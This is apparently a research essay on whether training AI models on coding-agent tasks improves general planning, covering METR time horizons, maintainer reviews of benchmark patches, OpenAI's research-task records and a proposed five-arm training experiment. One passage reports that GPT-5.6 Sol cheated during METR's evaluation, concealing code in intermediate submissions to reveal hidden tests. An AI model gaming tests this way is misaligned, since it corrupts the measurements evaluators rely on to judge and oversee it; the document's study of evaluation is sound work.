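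The result shows that general-purpose models can apply their skills to a much wider range of work than one would expect from their coding scores alone. The lead also holds with a different robot. On a companion test with a robot arm, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 79 points, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75.

Coding skill played a part, because the models acted by writing and running programs. But the test can't show whether their wider ability came from coding practice, since all the models had a great deal of it and there was no version without it for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 18 more episodes than Fable 5.2, although these two models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) connects an earlier Astra model's skill with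 a jump in spatial reasoning, which had also appeared in its 3D models of houses and car parts.

How a model controls a robot also affects its results. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. A model's performance on the same chore could therefore change a lot even if its planning ability stayed the same.

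## Task length and use in real work

Pass rates on bug fixes and profits from vending machines are measured in different units, so it is hard to say whether a model is further ahead in one field than in another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In principle, the same scale covers the username bug, which might take a newcomer to Django an hour, and the kettle launch, which might take 40 hours of work spread over months.

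### How METR estimates a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which used 170 tasks. The current version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, explains that skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.

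METR then runs the agent six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, 33% on a 24-hour task and 80% on a 3-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 3 hours.

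The horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

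METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. The kettle launch counts as long because the printing date depends on the safety mark and the budget depends on how the stock is transported. The factory's eight weeks' notice doesn't add to the task's length, because nobody works on the launch during that time.

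### The newest figures

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says that the suite has few very long tasks, that many of the human times for those tasks are guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly all the other tasks. METR (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite take a person eight hours or more.

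In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart of time horizons, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one case the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends heavily on whether such runs count as failures, so a single number would mean little.

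In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on its performance on one machine-learning task and on information that Anthropic supplied. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

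The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America gives a more recent figure of once every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

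Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for 26 models varies with the time a task takes humans, without assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

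The suite is also vulnerable to the tuning that affects other coding benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the leading models' progress in 2025 was at task lengths between one and four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks. A developer who trained on similar tasks could have moved the trend noticeably.

### Growth in software and in other fields

In 2025, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but grew about as fast. Self-driving improved more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

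Parallel growth in task horizons shows that progress has not been confined to software, but it does not show that coding skills have transferred to other fields. Suppose that a model's horizon is 16 hours for software and 15 minutes for planning product launches, and that both double every five months. After 15 months they are 128 hours and 2 hours. As with correlated benchmark scores, coding practice, better general training or separate practice in each field could produce the same pattern.

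A change in only one of the trends would be more informative. If developers trained models much more on coding, and the software horizon began doubling faster while the launch horizon kept doubling at its old rate, little of the benefit from the extra training could have carried over.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools in this way, but it had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change. It also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check. These results are what one would expect if the gains from recent training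 were limited to tasks similar to the trained ones, though four measures are only weak evidence for this.

### Passing tests and being useful

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers know no more about the background than a new employee would. Most jobs are messier. To see how much this matters in programming, METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would accept agents' SWE-bench Verified patches into the project.

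METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Because maintainers also disagree about human work, they judged human-written patches for comparison, and METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by the human rate. For example, if maintainers accepted 35% of an agent's patches and 70% of the human ones, the agent's adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the share of agents' patches that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev's summary. Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to do the main job.

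Some of these faults are failures of planning in the broad sense, since an agent that breaks other code has not kept track of what must stay the same, while others are matters of style. METR also cautions that the result doesn't show a fundamental limit, because the agents had one try, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. The evidence that maintainers' acceptance had risen more slowly than benchmark scores was weaker. If that held for current models, part of the recent progress on coding benchmarks would be of little use even to programmers, and less improvement could transfer to planning a kettle launch.

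In an earlier and smaller study, METR (2025) compared the same two kinds of scoring, tests and human review, on 18 real issues from two large repositories. Maintainers had fixed these issues in 1.3 hours on average. The agents performed substantially worse when reviewers looked at the whole change than when they were scored by tests alone.

Those issues came from a randomised trial of developer productivity, which assigned each task at random to be done with or without access to AI. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, even though the tools had good benchmark scores and the developers believed that AI had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports the 19% slowdown.

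In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI saved developers time instead. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the true savings are probably larger than estimated. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helped most.

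Neither trial measures planning separately. An agent can save a developer hours by writing code quickly while the developer makes every decision. An agent with a sound plan can also waste hours if its code is careless and someone has to read and correct it.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Records from AI companies are more recent and cover longer assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined coding agents' contribution to the company's own research and estimated how often they completed assignments without human intervention, grouping the assignments by how long a person would have needed. The first two rows below show the main figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows come from drawing METR's curve through those two points, placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7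 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are very rough, especially at 80%, which lies far outside the two bands. They suggest that the 50% horizon in real research work is much shorter than on METR's tasks but doubled about every five months, close to the pace on those tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. On this reading, agents became much more likely to complete long assignments but only slightly more reliable on short ones. If agents failed only because each step carried a constant chance of a fatal mistake, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 10 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. Something besides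 length must be causing failures on short tasks, such as unclear instructions or missing access.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same report and from Google's figures. He puts the 80% horizon of the leading models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, a figure extrapolated from METR's measurements through Epoch AI's general index. He compares this with horizons 133 times shorter at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times shorter at Google (about 9 minutes).

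The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability if some real assignments are impossible. If a tenth of them fail because the data don't exist or the idea is wrong, an agent must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could greatly shorten its horizon. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, while a researcher may not know that an assignment was hopeless until the agent has tried it. Naam's criticism is stronger as a warning against treating benchmark horizons as forecasts for everyday work. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reported its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

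Success also varied by the kind of work. OpenAI's estimated success rate between August and mid-October was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. One might expect the reverse if practice at writing code mainly made agents better at writing code. Monitoring, like the kettle launch, requires an agent to keep track of a process for hours and notice when it departs from expectations. But monitoring may simply be easier, and the two figures don't compare tasks of equal length.

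"Without human intervention" is also a narrower standard than usefulness. A nearly complete job that a person could finish in two minutes would fail on this measure. A person may also accept work without noticing a fault in it.

### Judging research ideas

Most of these records mix choosing what to do with doing it. Asking a model only to judge research proposals partly separates the two, because coding skill helps little with that task.

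Models still judge AI safety proposals less well than human researchers do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps only slightly better than chance.

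In its November update, METR found similar weaknesses. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Someone judging a proposal has to do so before there are any results, as a manager does when choosing a launch plan. These scores are therefore relevant to planning, but they don't show whether coding practice helped or hurt. *TASTE* also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

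### How users' choices affect the record

In a benchmark every model gets the same tasks, but at work people choose which tasks to give an agent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents never improved. Suppose that an agent consistently completes 60% of routine assignments and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 26% of its assignments are routine, its success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what it is good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the rate rises to 46%. OpenAI reported these same two rates for tasks of two to four hours. The agents very probably improved, given their progress on fixed tests, but the success rates alone can't establish that.

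*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) found that people gave the company's coding agent, Codex, longer and harder tasks as it improved. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. If users saved their hardest problems for the newest agent, its success rate would understate the improvement.

Some of the rise in completion rates may come from better harnesses or larger budgets. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says such increases could have several causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in the harness.

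Field records outside software are scarce, though Hong's test of models on Epoch AI's own work is an exception. More should be possible soon, because the number of individual Codex users who are not developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025, by OpenAI's count. But usage figures show only what people asked for, not whether the result worked. To judge how well an agent planned a product launch, for example, someone would have to record its plan, people's changes to it, and whether the product arrived on time.

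## A study that would separate the two explanations

Records of real work can't show why an agent improved, because the model, the harness and the tasks people choose all change together. A controlled experiment can hold most of these constant. Mehta and colleagues came close to such an experiment for coding, but they trained one model once and had no comparison group. DeepSeek tested models on tasks outside software, but compared two models with different training histories. A better study would train copies of one model on different kinds of work and test all of them on new planning tasks. The results could distinguish a real gain in planning from one limited to coding benchmarks.

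### Five copies of one model

The study has five groups, or arms, which differ only in their training.

| Arm | Training tasks | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Repository and terminal work | Tests the practice in question |
| Other agent work | Purchasing, travel, office work, customer service | Shows what direct practice achieves |
| Single-turn coding | Programming problems with one written answer | Gives practice in code and reasoning, but not in acting over many steps |
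| Mixture | Half coding agent tasks, half other agent work | Shows whether coding can replace some direct practice |
| Nothing further | None | Gives the starting level |

The four trained arms get equal computing power rather than equal numbers of tasks. A repository task can take 100 steps, while a programming problem takes one answer, so equal numbers would give the coding agents far more training. All four arms use reinforcement learning without examples from a stronger model, since those examples might themselves teach planning.

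Each arm also needs tasks of suitable difficulty, because the model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using only tasks that the starting model solved on some attempts but not all.

Ideally, the starting model would have had little coding-agent training. A model straight from pretraining qualifies, but it usually can't follow a harness's instructions. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to run such models as agents without training them, by having them continue the text of a trajectory. This would measure the starting level, but every copy should still get the same brief training in tool use before the arms diverge. Otherwise the untrained arm could score lower just because it can't operate the harness.

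Each arm needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the same recipe can give quite different results. On medical-records tasks in one harness, a model from one of Lee and colleagues' training runs scored 16.9%, while the average over four runs was 25.1%.

### New tasks in several harnesses

People outside the training team write the test tasks after the training data is final. Most are planning tasks, such as product launches, purchasing and travel, and the rest are new coding tasks. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, dates help to screen out tasks a model may have seen but don't guarantee that the remaining tasks are new to it. For example, an author might rework an old exercise. This risk matters less here than in most comparisons, because anything the starting model remembers from pretraining should help all five arms about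 equally.

Every arm takes the tests in at least three harnesses, including one that no arm used in training. One harness should let the agent write and run programs, and another should let it only fill in forms and send messages. If the coding arm leads only when it can write programs, it is applying its coding skill to new tasks and may not plan any better.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Result | Benchmark-only | General-agent | Common-cause |
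|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding benchmark | Coding arm improves most | Coding arm improves most | Trained arms improve about equally, if at all |
| New coding tasks | Most of the coding arm's gain disappears | Most of the gain remains | Trained arms improve about equally, if at all |
| Planning: coding arm against untrained arm | No difference | Coding arm is better | Coding arm is better only if the other trained arms are too |
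| Planning: coding arm against single-turn arm | No difference | Coding arm is better | No difference |
| Repeating the study with a stronger starting model | No clear prediction | Coding arm keeps its lead in planning | Every arm plans better, including the untrained one |

The comparison with the single-turn arm is the most informative. Both arms practise coding and may learn to reason for longer, but only the coding agents practise acting, seeing the result and changing course. If the coding agents improve on new coding tasks but not on planning, the benefit of the training is limited to coding.

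The arm trained on other agent work will probably plan best, whichever hypothesis is right, because its training most resembles the test. It is still useful for judging the size of the coding arm's gain. If it gains 16 points on planning and the coding arm gains 4, then for the same computing power, training on coding improves planning a quarter as much as training on other agent work.

The researchers should publish their main comparison and its threshold before training starts, since five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons and one could look impressive by chance. Zhu set a good example in his study of leaderboard scores. One of his hypotheses would pass only if adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9, and he reported that the hypothesis had failed.

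### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can do badly on a planning test because it plans badly or because its training included no tests of that form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed a method called train-before-test, which trains all models on the same task-specific material before comparing them, to remove differences in familiarity.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They trained a separate copy of every model for every benchmark, 1,464 in all. They then measured how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models, using Kendall's tau:

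τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the extra training and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Much of the apparent specialisation among these models evidently came from unequal preparation. Models with more pretraining compute also tended to score higher on that component, which fits the common-cause hypothesis, at least for small models on short tests.

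Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version of the method that uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model trains on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions, where the training software treats the model's most common answer as correct. In published results, several developers' fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the original by 27 points on average. After every model had the same preparation, the lead almost vanished. A version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

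Neither study tested agents. Wang and Heckel leave agent tasks to future work and warn that majority voting doesn't suit code, where agreement among several attempts is a poor sign of correctness. Planning is also difficult to test this way, because practice on planning tasks would teach the skill that the test should measure.

Lee and colleagues offer a way around this, which they call harness rehearsal. The instructions list every operation, so the model practises using the interface without having to work out a solution. A rehearsal for the kettle launch would tell the agent which message to send to the printer and where to record the reply. Lee and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, which learned by imitating successful trajectories. These are its success rates in the harness used for the test:

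| Tasks | No training | Rehearsal only | Task practice in other harnesses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls over several turns | 44.6% | 32.5% | 8.5% | 58.8% |
| Medical records | 3.7% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 18.0% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 37.0% |

Task practice alone lowered the score from 44.6% to 8.5%, but adding rehearsal raised it to 58.8%, so the model had learned something useful that it couldn't express through that interface. Without the second result, the practice would have looked harmful. Coding training could likewise improve a model's planning without the gain showing in its scores.

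But rehearsing function calls in one format cut the model's score in another from 33.5% to zero, so the study would need a separately rehearsed copy for each harness. Lee and colleagues found no such drop after reinforcement learning in a single harness, which is another reason to train the arms that way. Testing each arm before and after rehearsal would show both what a user would get from the model and what the model has learned.

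### A transfer ratio and its traps

To compare gains on tests of different difficulty, researchers can calculate the share of the remaining errors that training removed:

share removed = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before).

Mehta and colleagues use this measure when they report that training closed 45% of the remaining gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The transfer ratio is the share removed on the planning test divided by the share removed on the coding test. In the five-arm study, the untrained arm supplies the "before" scores. These invented results show how the ratio works and how it can mislead:

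| Case | Coding score | Errors removed | Planning score | Errors removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound tests | 60% → 80% | 50% | 40% → 52% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Planning near its ceiling, lucky run | 60% → 80% | 50% | 96% → 98% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Planning near its ceiling, unlucky run | 60% → 80% | 50% | 96% → 94% | −50% | −1.0 |
| Broken coding tasks counted as errors | 60% → 65% | 12.5% | 40% → 46% | 10% | 0.8 |
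| Same scores, broken coding tasks excluded | 60% → 65% out of a possible 70% | 50% | 40% → 46% | 10% | 0.2 |

When scores are near the ceiling, a difference of four tasks in 100 separates apparently perfect transfer from serious harm. Broken tasks also distort the result. If 30% of the coding tasks are impossible, the model has removed half of the errors it could, but the usual calculation gives one-eighth. This makes the coding gain look too small and the transfer too large. Memorised coding solutions inflate the coding gain and make transfer look weaker than it is. Calculating the ratio from new, checked coding tasks reduces both problems.

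Cao and colleagues' bug-fixing model has a ratio of about 0.07 from SWE-bench Verified to WebArena. In the other direction, Surge AI's office-trained model has a ratio of about 0.38 from unused office tasks to SWE-Bench Pro. The contrast is only suggestive, because the office figure depends on a test of just 40 tasks and neither experiment had a comparison arm.

### How many tasks and training runs

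Suppose that one arm solves a share p of the tasks and another a share q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

tasks. For a rise from 60% to 65%, n is about 1,470.

This formula assumes that the two arms attempt different tasks. If they attempt the same ones, the tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise, and only the disagreements count. Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* recommends this kind of paired analysis, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for planning such comparisons. If b is the share of tasks that only the better arm solves and c the share that only the other arm solves, the number needed is roughly

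n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

| Rise from 60% to | Tasks per arm, unpaired | Tasks in total, paired, if c is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 9,330 | 2,360 |
| 65% | 1,470 | 470 |
| 70% | 350 | 160 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 |

A value of 5% for c is realistic. Surge AI's office-trained model newly solved about 77 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and no longer solved about 35, or 4.8%.

Running each task several times also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the variation between answers is typically larger. If it makes up two-thirds of the variance, four attempts per task instead of one halve the total variance.

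A benchmark of 20 tasks can seldom show whether one model is better than another. On SWE-Marathon, the model that Mehta and colleagues trained solved five tasks and the original solved one. Even if the trained model's five included the task that the original solved, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125. Getting p below 0.05 would take at least six new successes, a gain of 30 percentage points, even with no losses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars badly understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks. For a model that solves none of 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 10% would also solve none 12% of the time.

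Adding test tasks cannot make up for too few training runs. If scores from runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, this variation alone gives the difference between two arms with one run each a standard error of 4.2 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about six runs per arm, even with unlimited tasks.

### Measuring planning in the trajectories

A higher success rate on planning tasks could still come from better arithmetic or fewer faulty tool calls. The trajectories can show whether the planning itself improved.

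| Part of planning | Measure | Example from the kettle launch |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing and ordering | A program checks the first full plan against the rules | The safety mark comes before the boxes |
| Tracking state | Compare what the agent believes with the records at set points | The agent's figure for committed money matches the accounts |
| Revising | After a failure, see whether the agent finds the cause and changes the affected steps | The factory slips, so the agent also moves the delivery booking |
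| Checking | See whether the agent tests the result against the requirements after its last change | It compares the final dates and costs with the brief |

Revision is the hardest to measure, because an agent whose first plan works has nothing to revise. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, solved this for terminal tasks by pairing tasks with changed versions. In the changed version, the goal stays the same but a condition that a successful agent relied on no longer holds. For example, a folder the agent could write to becomes read-only, and the agent gets no warning. A launch test could do the same by making the factory run two weeks late in only one version.

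A language model then labelled each trajectory by whether the agent noticed the change, then found its cause, then revised its approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models about the change, the models recovered on average 72% of the points they had lost. Comparing announced and unannounced changes therefore helps to separate the ability to discover a problem from the ability to deal with it.

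Singh and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary terminal tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. The gap widened by more than 16 points, although both rates rose by just over half in relative terms. When changed tasks made up half the training set, the success rate on new changed tasks reached at least 27.6%. Coding practice may therefore teach revision much better when the environment sometimes breaks the agent's assumptions. The coding arm could include a version with such tasks.

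Measuring an agent's planning can also change it. When Singh and colleagues asked a trained model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, its success on changed tasks rose from 29.5% to 32.6% without further training. Labelling trajectories afterwards is safer, with judges who don't know which arm they are reading. The judges should also read a random sample of all the runs to catch new faults as well as improvements. More checking or exploring isn't always better planning. One reward for well-explained exploration cut success on changed tasks from 37.9% to 25.1%.

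### What outsiders can do

University groups could run all five arms on a small open-weight model with public training tasks. Lee and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Four trained arms with six runs each require 24 training runs, which is feasible at that size but very expensive for a model like Kimi K2.7 Code. Mehta and colleagues used 64 high-end graphics processors for a single run on that model, even though they trained only a small adapter.

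The main weakness of an outside study is the starting model. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish all their training data, so the model in the "untrained" arm may already have had a lot of training on coding. The study would then measure only the effect of adding more of it. Small models may also respond differently to this training than leading ones.

Only a leading laboratory can take one of its models from before the coding-agent stage and repeat the later training both with the coding tasks and with other tasks in their place. It also has the records needed to check the test tasks against its training data. Outsiders could still write the planning tasks, keep them private and score the results without knowing which version of the model produced them. The laboratory would not have to release its training data or models, but it would have to give the outsiders access to the trained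 copies and agree in advance to publish the results with an audit trail.
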